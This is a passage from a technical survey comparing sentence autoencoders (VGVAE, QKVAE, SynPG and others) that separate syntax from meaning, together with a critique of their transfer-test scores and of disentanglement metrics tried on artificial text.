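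Both groups summarise each system in one number, the geometric mean of its differences in BLEU and tree distance. DSS-VAE gets 4.83 and polarized-VAE 4.88, which is nearly the same. Five people also compared the outputs of DSS-VAE, polarized-VAE and a plain VAE on 100 examples and picked the best for each criterion. Polarized-VAE won on meaning in 65% of the examples and DSS-VAE in 24%. On syntax, DSS-VAE won in 58% and polarized-VAE in 31%. The combined score does not show that the two systems have opposite strengths. The separate BLEU and tree distance scores also need to be compared with care. The plain VAE in Balasubramanian and colleagues' own test has a BLEU of 4.75 with the meaning source, not 6.81, so the two test set-ups were evidently not identical.

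### The triples in Chinese and in translation

In their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues trained VGVAE on pairs of translations instead of paraphrases, reasoning that a sentence and its translation share their meaning but differ in syntax. As before, the model swaps the meaning variables within a pair, so the Chinese sentence's meaning variable helps rebuild the English sentence. Each language has its own syntax encoder, and both share the meaning encoder. Trained on five million Chinese–English pairs from film subtitles, an enlarged model reaches a BLEU of 12.5 on the English triples, close to the 2019 model's 13.6, and the same tree distance, 6.7, without training on any English paraphrase pairs.

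They also built 800 Chinese triples, 378 of them from Chinese subtitles and the others by translating and heavily editing English ones. Copying the meaning source gives a BLEU of 49.0 and a tree distance of 18.7, so meaning sources and references evidently share much more wording than in English. Copying the syntax source gives a BLEU of 6.2 and a distance of 13.9. The enlarged model has a BLEU of 16.6 and a distance of 15.5. Copying the meaning source for one triple in four and the syntax source for the rest would give a BLEU of about 17 and a distance of about 15.1, so the model does no better than copying on these two measures. It does better on METEOR, with 24.8 against roughly 20.5 for the mixture. The Chinese result is therefore weak evidence of transfer, although the paper presents it side by side with the English one.

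Translation gives a cleaner contrast, because an ordinary translation system ignores the syntax source. With Chinese meaning sources and English syntax sources, Google Translate has a BLEU of 14.5 and a tree distance of 11.6, while the enlarged VGVAE has 12.1 and 6.6. Annotators also rated 79 outputs of each system for structural similarity to the syntax source on a scale from 1 to 5. Google Translate averaged 2.4 and VGVAE 3.5. Both the ratings and the tree edit distances indicate that the syntax variable controls form across languages.

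The transfer again loses some of the meaning. In one example, the meaning comes from a Chinese sentence saying that the speaker is tired of someone's late-night visits, and the syntax comes from a sentence saying that their delay drove him crazy. The model's English output is "your visitor made me tired".

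## A model trained without labels compared with supervised models: the QKVAE experiments

VGVAE learned to separate syntax from meaning using paraphrase pairs and a part-of-speech tagger. In *Exploiting Inductive Bias in Transformers for Unsupervised Disentanglement of Syntax and Semantics*, Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah (2022) tried to get a similar separation from unlabelled sentences, relying instead on the architecture of their model's decoder. They compared this model, QKVAE, with four others on the triples of Chen and colleagues.

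### Keys for syntax, values for meaning

QKVAE's decoder is a Transformer, the type of network behind BERT and nearly all later language models. Transformers move information around by attention, which works on three sets of vectors called queries, keys and values. To produce a word, the decoder forms a query and takes its dot product with every key. A function called softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the average of the values under those weights:

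Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ)V

Suppose there are two values, one for "dog" and one for "man", and the query's dot products with their keys are 3 and 1. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, so the decoder receives mostly "dog". Changing the keys changes these weights, but the content being weighted comes only from the values.

An ordinary decoder computes its keys and values from the same vectors. QKVAE's decoder instead takes its keys from the syntax variable and its values from the meaning variable, which consists of four vectors. Swapping the two variables leaves VGVAE's basic objective unchanged, but in QKVAE they aren't interchangeable because they enter the decoder at different points. Separating variables without labels always requires a built-in assumption of this kind.

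The researchers illustrate the idea with four values and two sets of keys:

| Values | child | to wear | cloak | winter | Decoded sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of keys | subject | main verb | object | unused | "A child wears a cloak." |
| Second set of keys | agent | main verb | passive subject | object of a preposition | "A cloak is worn, in winter, by a child" |

This made-up example assumes a decoder with one layer and one attention head. The real decoder has four layers with several heads each, and its keys need not match any grammatical role linguists recognise. The example also shows that the syntax variable can decide part of the content, which is a limit of the design. The second set of keys makes the sentence passive but also adds that it is winter.

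QKVAE's architecture does not keep grammatical form out of the values. The encoder reads the whole sentence in order for both variables, whereas VGVAE's meaning encoder averages the words. In early trials, QKVAE stored the entire sentence in the meaning variable and did not use the syntax variable. Lowering the KL weight on the syntax variable did not help. The researchers fixed the problem by training first with no KL penalty, then raising the penalty on the meaning variable between steps 3,000 and 6,000 and the penalty on the syntax variable between steps 7,000 and 20,000. For a while, only the meaning variable was penalized for storing information, which is probably why the model began to use the syntax variable.

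Felhi and colleagues believe that QKVAE is the first model to encode syntax and meaning in variables assigned to them without supervision. Whether it is depends on what counts as supervision, because Balasubramanian and colleagues had already trained a version of polarized-VAE without human labels or parses, using word overlap as a stand-in for meaning and sentence length as a stand-in for syntax.

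### What each comparison model was given

The five models differ in their training signals, and also in the amount of text they saw and the weights they started from.

| Model | Labels used in training | Training text | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGVAE | Paraphrase pairs, part-of-speech tags | About half a million pairs | GloVe word vectors |
| SynPG | Parse trees | About 21 million sentences | GloVe word vectors |
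| Optimus | None | One sentence from each VGVAE pair | Pretrained on BERT and GPT-2 |
| ADVAE | None | One sentence from each VGVAE pair | BART |
| QKVAE | None | One sentence from each VGVAE pair | BART |

*Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs* (Huang and Chang, 2021) introduces SynPG, which has one encoder for the words of a sentence, without their order, and another for its parse tree, without the words. The decoder learns to rebuild the sentence from both encodings. To paraphrase, the user supplies the words of one sentence and the tree of another. Huang and Chang also trained a version whose first encoder receives the words in order. That version nearly always copied its input, and its outputs had the requested top-level structure in 33.5% of cases, compared with 33.6% for plain copying and 71.0% for SynPG.

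Huang and Chang call SynPG unsupervised because it needs no paraphrase pairs. Felhi and colleagues list it as supervised because it needs a parser. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the claim that QKVAE competes with "supervised" models depends partly on counting SynPG as supervised.

The model in *Optimus* (2020) connects a BERT encoder to a GPT-2 decoder through a single latent vector. It is not designed to divide that vector into syntax and meaning. Felhi and colleagues fine-tuned it on their own training sentences.

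ADVAE, an earlier model by the same group, is QKVAE without the syntax variable, and its latent vectors supply both keys and values. Both models start from the weights of BART, a Transformer pretrained to repair damaged text. ADVAE is the most informative comparison because it differs from QKVAE mainly in the feature under test.

### Is the reference nearer to the meaning source or the syntax source?

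In the first experiment, Felhi and colleagues encoded all three sentences of each triple and counted how often the reference lay closer to the meaning source than to the syntax source. A good meaning variable should score near 100%, a good syntax variable near 0%, and a variable with no relevant information about 50%.

| Model | Meaning variable | Syntax variable |
|---|---|---|
| VGVAE | 99.9 | 14.8 |
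| SynPG | 93.4 | 26.5 |
| Optimus (undivided) | 91.8 | – |
| ADVAE | 39.5 | 40.0 |
| QKVAE | 89.2 | 26.4 |

A high score in the first column can't show that a model separates syntax from meaning. QKVAE's meaning variable scores 89.2, but Optimus scores 91.8 with a single vector that holds everything. A vector can contain the whole syntax of a sentence and still place paraphrases close together if meaning or shared vocabulary dominates the distance. The evidence for separation is the difference between the two columns, which is 63 points for QKVAE, 67 for SynPG and 85 for VGVAE.

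SynPG's syntax encoder receives a parse tree with the words removed, so it can't store vocabulary, yet it places the reference nearer to the meaning source in 26.5% of the triples. QKVAE's syntax variable scores almost the same, 26.4, so its score doesn't show that meaning leaks in about a quarter of the triples. VGVAE's syntax variable scores lower, at 14.8, even though we know from its outputs that it carries particular words. The score only ranks two distances, so we can infer little from it about what else a variable contains.

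ADVAE has no designated variables for syntax and meaning, so the paper uses the development triples to pick the latent vector that leans most towards each. Both vectors score about 40, so even the one picked for meaning leans slightly towards syntax. QKVAE, which has a separate syntax variable, scores 89 on its meaning variable. This is the best evidence in the paper that the key and value design matters, though it compares one selected ADVAE vector with QKVAE's whole meaning variable.

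In his doctoral thesis, Felhi also changed one latent vector at a time and measured how far each change stayed within a single grammatical role, such as the subject. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, QKVAE's concentration score was 1.05 and ADVAE's was 0.23. This fits the idea that ADVAE's vectors carried sentence structure as well as content.

### The transfer test

The second experiment is the transfer test, which QKVAE, VGVAE and SynPG can perform without adaptation. For ADVAE, the researchers took the two vectors most associated with syntax from one source and the two most associated with meaning from the other. For Optimus, they averaged the vectors of the two sources and decoded the result. This is a useful control because it shows what a system can achieve by blending two sentences without identifying which part of the vector encodes syntax.

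Felhi and colleagues scored meaning by the cosine similarity of sentence vectors from ParaBART, discussed below. For syntax they used tree edit distance and template matching, a measure from Huang and Chang. Template matching cuts both constituency trees off after the second level and counts the pairs whose remaining trees are identical. The template of "He eats apples." is a sentence consisting of a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. They also added a stricter version that keeps three levels.

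| Output | Similarity to meaning source | Similarity to syntax source | Tree distance to syntax source | Two-level match, % | Three-level match, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: the two unrelated sources | 0.14 | 0.14 | 13.0 | 40.3 | 4.8 |
| Ceiling: the human reference | 0.84 | 0.16 | 5.9 | 84.3 | 45.8 |
| Optimus, averaged vectors | 0.34 | 0.39 | 9.2 | 61.6 | 23.6 |
| ADVAE | 0.19 | 0.17 | 10.3 | 54.3 | 19.2 |
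| QKVAE | 0.35 | 0.19 | 7.2 | 68.2 | 39.5 |
| SynPG | 0.87 | 0.13 | 13.5 | 74.1 | 10.5 |
| VGVAE | 0.58 | 0.18 | 3.3 | 86.4 | 64.1 |

The measures have different scales, and 40% of unrelated sentence pairs share a two-level template, so the raw scores are hard to compare. Felhi and colleagues publish only these. The percentages below rescale them so that 0% is the score for two unrelated sentences and 100% is the score for the human reference.

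| Output | Meaning | Tree distance | Two-level match | Three-level match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus, averaged vectors | 29% | 54% | 48% | 46% |
| ADVAE | 7% | 38% | 32% | 35% |
| QKVAE | 30% | 82% | 63% | 85% |
| SynPG | 104% | −7% | 77% | 14% |
| VGVAE | 63% | 137% | 105% | 145% |

QKVAE thus recovers most of the achievable syntax but less than a third of the achievable meaning. On meaning it does no better than the averaged Optimus vectors. The Optimus outputs are closer in meaning to the syntax source (0.39) than to the meaning source (0.34), as one would expect from a blend. QKVAE's outputs have a similarity of 0.19 to the syntax source, barely above the floor, so the little content they carry over comes from the meaning source.

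ADVAE transfers almost nothing. Its outputs do not match the syntax source's template significantly more often than the meaning source's, according to tests in Felhi's thesis. Yet it covers 38% of the range on tree distance. Its outputs are 10.3 edits from the syntax source and 11.9 from the meaning source, closer to both than the sources are to each other. This suggests that plain, short outputs get a better tree distance whatever their syntax source, and that measuring from the floor of 13.0 somewhat overstates every model's transfer.

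Two of the models exceed the ceiling because they copy one of their sources. SynPG scores 104% on meaning because it tends to return the meaning source with little or no change. Given "we have destroyed the 49th armored division." as the meaning source and "concomitant usage is not recommended." as the syntax source, it returned the first sentence unchanged. This copying also leaves its trees slightly further from the syntax source than those of unrelated sentences. VGVAE exceeds the ceiling on all three measures of syntax. It copies the syntax source's form more closely than the human editors did, which also explains the damage to its content. Given "does it have a coach?" as the meaning source and "that's a phone switcher, right?" as the syntax source, it wrote "that's a coach coach, right ?"

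*SMCLM* (2025) shows the same effect on Quora questions. The unchanged input has an embedding similarity of 87.6 to the human paraphrase, compared with 79.5 for GPT-3.5's output and 79.6 for GPT-4o-mini's. A system that scores higher than competent paraphrasers may only have paraphrased less.

Which model comes second depends on the syntax measure. On two-level templates, SynPG scores 74.1 and QKVAE 68.2. On three-level templates, SynPG scores 10.5 and QKVAE 39.5, and on tree distance SynPG does worse than the floor. Someone could therefore argue either that parses help or that they are unnecessary by choosing which measure to report.

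SynPG follows the top two levels of the parse but nearly always gets the third wrong, perhaps because of how Felhi and colleagues ran it. Huang and Chang describe two modes, one in which the user supplies the full parse and one in which the user supplies only the top two levels and a second network generates the rest. SynPG's results look like those of the second mode, but the QKVAE paper says only that the researchers used SynPG's embedding of the syntax source. Alternatively, SynPG may force all the words of the meaning source into the target form, even when they don't fit, because it receives one vector for each word. Given "they took the lunch boxes ?" and the form of "have you given me your hands ?", it produced "do they boxes took the lunch ?"

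Averaging tree distances over 800 triples also gives long sentences more influence than short ones, because the range of possible distances differs between sentences. For the same reason, *SPENCE* (2026), which uses tree edit distance to rank rewordings of database questions, treats its rankings as valid only within a single question. Rescaling each triple's distance between its own floor and ceiling before averaging would fix the imbalance, but no one seems to have published the scores for individual triples.

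### METEOR and ParaBART as judges of meaning

Earlier studies of these triples scored meaning mainly by shared words, using BLEU, METEOR and similar measures. Felhi and colleagues also computed METEOR but decided not to rely on it. First, the references score higher against the syntax sources, which are unrelated in meaning (12.1), than against the averaged Optimus outputs, which contain some of the right content (10.8). Second, VGVAE's outputs score almost the same against the syntax source (15.3) as against the meaning source (17.6). With ParaBART, those scores are 0.18 and 0.58.

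METEOR also penalizes new word choices, and VAE-based models often replace a word with a related one. For "they took the lunch boxes ?", VGVAE wrote "have they taken them your snacks ?", and QKVAE turned "armored division" into "military force".

The researchers treat VGVAE's close METEOR scores as a fault of the measure, but the scores may partly reflect real copying. VGVAE copies function words from the syntax source, as in the "of course" example. These copies count towards METEOR scores but barely affect ParaBART scores. A test for words leaking from the syntax source should therefore keep METEOR, even if a test for transfer of meaning should not.

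Huang, Huang and Chang (2021) introduced ParaBART in *Disentangling Semantics and Syntax in Sentence Embeddings with Pre-trained Language Models*. The model receives a sentence and the parse of a paraphrase, and learns to write the paraphrase. Since the parse supplies the form, the sentence's vector only has to supply the content. A second network is trained to predict the mix of phrase types in the original sentence from that vector, while the encoder is trained to prevent accurate predictions. ParaBART's similarity scores have an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings over six test sets, compared with 0.68 for VGVAE's meaning variable. On ordinary sentences, ParaBART also measures similarity in meaning better than word overlap does.

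ParaBART should still be used with caution here because it was trained on a million pairs from ParaNMT, the corpus that also supplied VGVAE's training pairs and the test triples. VGVAE may therefore have learned the same criteria for paraphrase as ParaBART, including the same mistakes, whereas QKVAE was trained without pairs.

The training also made ParaBART less sensitive to word order, which carries meaning as well as form. A probe for detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped was 90.5% accurate on BART's averaged vectors and 72.4% accurate on ParaBART's. SynPG's outputs get a higher ParaBART score than the human references, although some of the outputs are as scrambled as the one about the lunch boxes. ParaBART seems to give high scores when the right words are present, in whatever order. Other probes show that some syntax remains in the vectors. Accuracy at predicting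 the sentence's top-level phrases was still 67.2%, down from 80.1%, so a change of form may still slightly lower the score of a faithful paraphrase.

Human ratings could settle these doubts, but the QKVAE paper has none. They matter for this kind of output because the raters in the study by Kumar and colleagues judged VGVAE's sentences far more harshly than an automatic classifier did. The seven QKVAE outputs in the paper range from good to unrelated. A reader would accept the form of the following three, but the meaning of only the first. For "don't be afraid." in the form of "there are still many places to go.", QKVAE wrote "there will be no need to worry.", which is excellent. For "an old lady in a cemetery." in the form of "that is a bad time for a war.", it wrote "this is a strange place for a woman." The sentence about lunch boxes became "have you heard of some lunch ?"

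### How many labels is the design worth?

Felhi and colleagues then asked how many labelled examples VGVAE needs to overtake QKVAE. They trained VGVAE five times each on 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 paraphrase pairs. For each size, they plotted the tree distance between its outputs and the syntax source against the ParaBART similarity between its outputs and the meaning source. VGVAE needed more than 50,000 pairs to beat QKVAE on both measures. Felhi's thesis describes the result slightly differently, calling QKVAE equivalent to VGVAE with 50,000 samples. They tested no sizes between 50,000 and 100,000, so VGVAE could overtake QKVAE anywhere in that interval.

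A curve like this is more useful than a single comparison because it measures the value of the design in labelled examples, which cost money. But the figure of 50,000 depends on several choices.

BART's weights are the largest of these. QKVAE starts with four encoder layers and four decoder layers of BART, pretrained on a large amount of English. VGVAE starts with GloVe vectors and has to learn everything else, including how to write English, from its training pairs, even when it has only 10,000. Felhi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the supervised models might gain from better embeddings. ADVAE also starts from BART but barely separates syntax from meaning, so pretraining alone doesn't produce the separation. Pretraining may still account for much of QKVAE's lead over a VGVAE with few labels. The missing experiment is a VGVAE built on BART and trained on the same small sets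 of pairs.

QKVAE also had far more sentences to learn from. It trained on one sentence from every pair in VGVAE's full training set, while the reduced VGVAE apparently trained only on its own subset. VGVAE's basic objective needs no labels, so the model could also have learned from the remaining sentences without their paraphrases. Someone with 10,000 labelled pairs and half a million unlabelled sentences would want to use both, but the curve doesn't cover that case.

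The two axes of the graph are also a problem because copying does well on both. Calculated from the published scores, a program that returned one of the two sources unchanged, chosen by coin toss for each triple, would have an average similarity to the meaning source of 0.57 and an average tree distance to the syntax source of 6.5. QKVAE does worse on both, with 0.35 and 7.2. VGVAE, trained on all its pairs, does better than the coin toss, with 0.58 and 3.3. When outputs are scored against the reference, the coin toss has a higher similarity than QKVAE (0.50 against 0.34) and the same tree distance (8.9).

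QKVAE is clearly not copying, since its similarity to the syntax source is 0.19, and copying one of the two sources at random would give 0.57. The label-budget graph leaves out similarity to the wrong source. On the two measures it does plot, QKVAE is a low baseline for VGVAE to beat.

QKVAE's development also used labels, although its training did not. The researchers chose the size of the variables and the number of meaning vectors by trial and error on the 500 development triples, which human editors had written. Eight or sixteen meaning vectors gave poor results, and a six-layer network gave very different results from run to run. Without the triples, the researchers could not have known to choose four vectors and four layers. Still, 500 triples are a small amount of supervision compared with 50,000 pairs. Scores on the 800 test triples are close to those on the development triples, so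 the choices don't seem to have overfitted.

All of this evidence comes from one set of English triples, taken from the same corpus as the training sentences. The QKVAE study did not use the Chinese triples of Chen and colleagues. Felhi's thesis names languages with freer word order, such as Arabic, as the next step. These would be a harder test because word order is a weaker clue to who did what.

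The abstract of the QKVAE paper calls the model's syntax transfer "competitive" with that of supervised models, but the results support this for only one of the two, SynPG. QKVAE beats SynPG on tree distance and three-level templates and comes close on two-level templates. VGVAE beats QKVAE on every measure of syntax and meaning. On meaning, QKVAE covers 30% of the range, and both supervised models cover more than twice as much. The paper calls the transfer of meaning "moderate", which is generous for a score equal to that of a blended vector.

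### Comparisons since 2022

No later study seems to have rerun QKVAE on the triples, so the 2022 comparison is still the only direct one. Later work has mostly moved away from training a new model without labels. Acevedo and colleagues look for the division between syntax and meaning inside an existing large language model. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* describes a method that learns the division from paraphrases and sentences that share a template, so it depends on labels again.

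The nearest successor, *Graph-Induced Syntactic-Semantic Spaces in Transformer-Based Variational AutoEncoders* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2023), also puts syntax and meaning in different parts of the attention formula. It gives Optimus a second encoder that reads parse trees, then puts the syntax vector into the queries and the meaning vector into both the keys and the values. QKVAE puts syntax in the keys instead. All the variants the paper compares keep syntax in the queries, so its results don't show which arrangement is better.

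Their tests show how much the encoder matters. When a single sentence encoder had to learn syntax as an extra task, a syntactic classifier was right 40% of the time using either variable. With a separate encoder for the trees, it was right 51% of the time using the syntax variable and 38% using the meaning variable. Zhang and colleagues count word order as part of meaning, so in their view the two variables must share some information.

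Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, used sentences from the same dataset to test control of syntax alone. They parsed the references, replaced every word with a question mark and asked models to fill in the tree with any sentence that fits. Scored by F1 against the requested tree, GPT-4 reached 47 with instructions only and 53 with five examples. About three in five of its outputs had the wrong number of words, often because it added an adjective or an adverb. Even with a correct sentence in the prompt, it reached only 70. GPT-4 is several generations behind the models of late 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of what prompting can do now.

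The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and guides its sampling. The model writes several candidate sentences in parallel. After each word, a tagger trained on hand-parsed text estimates how well each candidate fits the tree so far, and the program regularly drops poor candidates and duplicates good ones. Proposing words that suit the part of speech at each position helps further. The method raised F1 from 12 to about 93 for GPT-2 large and from 35 to about 93 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. However, it reduced variety, and GPT-2's outputs became repetitive.

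A syntax score of 93 is far higher than any latent-variable model achieved, but it comes from a sampler that uses a parser during generation, and the test has no meaning source. The sampler can fill the tree with any content, whereas QKVAE has to express a particular sentence in a form that may not suit it.

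## Disentanglement metrics tried on artificial text

Disentanglement metrics compare each coordinate of a representation with a list of known factors and score how cleanly the coordinates separate those factors, whereas similarity and transfer tests treat each variable as a whole. A representation is disentangled if its coordinates separate the factors and entangled if they mix them. The metrics need no generated sentences, human ratings or reference outputs, but they require the correct value of every factor for every example. Nobody has those values for ordinary text, so the main study of these metrics on language used artificial sentences.

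### Scores designed for images

Disentanglement metrics come from research on images, where a program can generate the data. The standard dSprites collection has 737,280 pictures, each containing one shape. The program varies the shape's type, size, orientation and position independently, so an experimenter can hold one factor fixed while the others vary. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) review the scores built on this idea in *Measuring Disentanglement*. Below, v₁ to v_M are the factors and z₁ to z_d are the coordinates of the representation.

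The β-VAE score is named after a VAE that multiplies the KL term by a constant, β. The experimenter picks a factor, draws L pairs of examples that share its value, and averages the differences between their representations z and z′:

a = (1/L) Σ |z − z′|

The vector a has one entry per coordinate, and the entry is zero for a coordinate that carries only the fixed factor. A linear classifier takes a as input and learns to predict which factor the experimenter fixed. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and random guessing among the M factors would score 1/M.

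The FactorVAE score uses batches of examples that share the same value of one factor. It divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the full dataset, finds the coordinate with the lowest variance in the batch, and predicts the fixed factor from that coordinate's index by majority vote. The score is again the accuracy. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* reports it as an error rate, so lower is better there.

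The mutual information gap, or MIG, uses no classifier:

MIG = (1/M) Σᵢ [I(vᵢ; z₍₁₎) − I(vᵢ; z₍₂₎)] / H(vᵢ)

I is mutual information, and H(vᵢ) is the entropy of the factor, or the uncertainty about it before the coordinates are known. z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the coordinates with the highest and second-highest mutual information with that factor. The gap is 1 if one coordinate determines the factor and no other coordinate is informative about it.

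Eastwood and Williams proposed three separate scores in 2018, known together as DCI. One trains a model to predict each factor from all the coordinates and reads off an importance Rᵢⱼ of coordinate j for factor i, such as the size of a regression weight. Disentanglement concerns one coordinate at a time:

Dⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ pᵢⱼ log_M pᵢⱼ, where pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rₖⱼ

Dⱼ is 1 if the coordinate matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score weights each coordinate by its share of the total importance. Completeness concerns one factor at a time:

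Cᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ qᵢⱼ log_d qᵢⱼ, where qᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Cᵢ is 1 if the predictions use only one coordinate. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. A syntax variable with 50 coordinates that encode only syntax would have perfect disentanglement but low completeness, so low completeness is not a flaw in such a variable.

### Two factors rotated by 45 degrees

Take two independent factors, v₁ and v₂, each with a standard normal distribution, and a representation that mixes them:

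z₁ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2

z₂ = (v₁ − v₂)/√2

This is the perfect representation, (v₁, v₂), rotated by 45 degrees and mirrored. Each coordinate has a correlation of 1/√2 with each factor, ignoring the sign. The mutual information of two normal variables with correlation ρ is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which here is −½ ln ½, or 0.35 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Both coordinates have this much mutual information with each factor, so the gap is zero for both factors. Yet a linear probe recovers both factors exactly, because v₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

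After a 30-degree rotation, the metrics give conflicting results. The table lists the scores you can calculate by hand, using linear regression weights for disentanglement.

| Rotation | β-VAE score | FactorVAE score | Information gap, before normalising | DCI disentanglement | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | maximal | 1.00 | exact |
| 30° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 nats | 0.05 | exact |
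| 45° | 0.50 (guessing) | 0.50 (guessing) | 0 | 0 | exact |

At a rotation of 30 degrees, fixing v₁ makes z₁ vary less than z₂, and fixing v₂ makes z₂ vary less than z₁. The classifiers in the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores use only that difference, so they always identify the fixed factor, even though each coordinate mixes both factors.

Carbonneau and colleagues argue that a metric should be robust to rotation, because the factors are still independent in the rotated space. This makes sense if the goal is to find out whether two separate directions exist, but not if the goal is to change one factor by changing one coordinate, which is no longer possible after a rotation. There is no reason to expect grammar to line up with a large language model's axes, so some researchers learn the rotation from data before they look for syntax.

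### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the choice between separated and mixed variables can be impossible to make from the data alone. Their theorem has these premises:

- There are at least two factors.
- The factors are continuous and independent, so their joint density is the product of their separate densities.
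- The observations x come from the factors z through some generating process P(x|z).
- The learner has only the observations, without labels.

Under these premises, infinitely many one-to-one functions f make every output depend on every input almost everywhere without changing the joint distribution of the factors. For normal factors, the 45-degree rotation is such a function. Locatello and colleagues show that others exist for distributions that a rotation would change, such as the uniform.

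Suppose the mixed variables ẑ = f(z) feed a second generating process that first undoes f and then runs the original process. Since ẑ has the same distribution as z, both processes produce the same distribution of observations. A representation that matches one set of variables coordinate by coordinate must mix the coordinates of the other. The observations give no reason to prefer either set, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this holds even with infinite data.

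The theorem doesn't rule out using extra training signals, as VGVAE does, or a design that favours one solution, as QKVAE does. Locatello and colleagues stress that such a design works only if the data also have the structure it assumes. An experimenter who knows the factors can still measure whether a trained model has found them. The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones (*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2020).

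Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to disentangle without labels. The random starting point and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Of the six metrics, all but modularity agreed strongly on three of the datasets and only mildly on the others. Modularity measures whether each coordinate has mutual information with just one factor.

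### Sentences built from known factors

In *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021) applied disentanglement methods and metrics from image research to text. They created two artificial datasets with known factors.

Each sentence in YNOC contains a year, a name, an occupation and a city, and follows one of three templates, such as "in Y, N was a/an O in C". The 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations, 30 cities and three templates combine to make 720,000 sentences.

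In the POS (part-of-speech) dataset, a simple sentence has a noun, a verb and another noun, with optional adjectives, an adverb and a preposition, which allows 16 structures. A typical sentence is "happy dogs really want big cats." Conjunctions join simple sentences into 279 complex structures. Each part of speech has only five words. The researchers capped each structure at 10,000 sentences, for a total of about 2.9 million. They treat each part of speech as a factor whose value is the chosen word. Unlike the factors in image data, some of these are missing from many sentences.

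Neither dataset tests whether a model separates syntax from meaning. All four factors in YNOC are content, and the only syntactic variation, the choice of template, isn't among them. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left meaning out of the POS dataset because they expected it to spread over several coordinates, and they had no metrics for groups of coordinates. The study tests the metrics on text, under conditions far easier than those of real language.

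Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary autoencoder with no KL term, a plain VAE, β-VAE, CCI-VAE and MAT-VAE. CCI-VAE holds the KL term at a chosen target, and MAT-VAE adds a penalty that encourages sparse vectors, in which most coordinates are close to zero. All the models used small LSTM networks, with four latent coordinates for YNOC and eight for POS, and the researchers trained each from five random starts. On images, β-VAE uses a KL weight above 1 to separate factors. On text, that would cause posterior collapse, so they used weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, which weaken the pressure to separate factors.

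The first test of the six metrics used two representations that were perfectly disentangled by construction. Both had four factors, each with 20 possible values. One stored each factor in a single coordinate and the other in two.

| Metric | One coordinate per factor | Two coordinates per factor |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE score | 100 | 100 |
| FactorVAE score | 100 | 100 |
| Modularity score | 100 | 100 |
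| Mutual information gap | 81.05 | 5.73 |
| DCI disentanglement | 66.47 | 63.45 |
| SAP | 4.68 | 3.98 |

SAP predicts each factor from one coordinate at a time and takes the difference in accuracy between the best and second-best coordinates. A perfect representation scored less than 5 out of 100, probably because a linear classifier can't distinguish 20 values from one coordinate.

The paper contains two errors that could mislead someone who reimplements these metrics. It says the FactorVAE score picks the coordinate with the largest variance, but it should be the smallest. With the largest, the perfect four-factor representation would score about 33, not 100, so the researchers probably ran the correct version. The appendix also swaps the formulas for disentanglement and completeness, so it is unclear which of the two the DCI row contains.

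The metrics gave inconsistent results on the trained models. The models' average scores differed little, and scores varied so much between random starts that no model was clearly best. The paper therefore counts how often each model ranks in the top three on a metric. MAT-VAE with weak KL pressure has seven top-three places on YNOC, although with six metrics it should have at most six. On POS it has one, while the ordinary autoencoder has three.

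The other columns of the same results show that a top-three place means little. The plain VAE collapsed on both datasets. Its reconstruction loss on YNOC is 13.48, almost exactly ln 720,000, which is the loss of a decoder that has learned the templates and word lists but has no information about the particular sentence. On POS its KL term is 0.01, so its latent vector carries almost no information, yet it has three top-three places there. The β-VAE with weight 0.2 also has three on YNOC, although only one of its four coordinates is active and one coordinate can't represent four factors separately. MAT-VAE, the strongest on YNOC, still has a reconstruction loss of 7.12, more than half the collapsed model's.

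Zhang and colleagues also varied how the decoder receives the vector, while holding the KL term constant. When the vector set the LSTM's starting memory, an average of 1.2 coordinates were active on YNOC and 2.2 on POS. Attaching it to every input word raised these averages to 2.0 and 4.0, and they report large improvements in the disentanglement scores. Doing both was no better. Withholding the previous words from the decoder, which should have forced it to rely on the vector, did not help either. The scores therefore depend partly on how the decoder receives the vector, so a comparison of two training methods has to keep this the same.

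The researchers then checked whether models with high disentanglement scores also kept the factors separate in the text they generated. In a toy language of four letters, each followed by a number from 1 to 20, they moved from one latent vector to another, changing one coordinate at a time. With an ideal representation, each step would change one letter's number. The trained model with the best β-VAE score changed only the first letter's number along the whole path, and the one with the best information gap changed only the first two, so these models had captured one and two of the four factors.

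Zhang and colleagues advise people working with text to try the β-VAE score first. It agreed most with the other metrics and correlated strongly with sparsity, the number of active coordinates and reconstruction quality. That makes it reasonable for ranking weak models, where the main question is whether the vector contains anything. But agreement with other metrics doesn't make it a good measure of separation, and in controlled tests it is one of the easiest metrics for a mixed representation to score well on.

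### Mixed representations that score high

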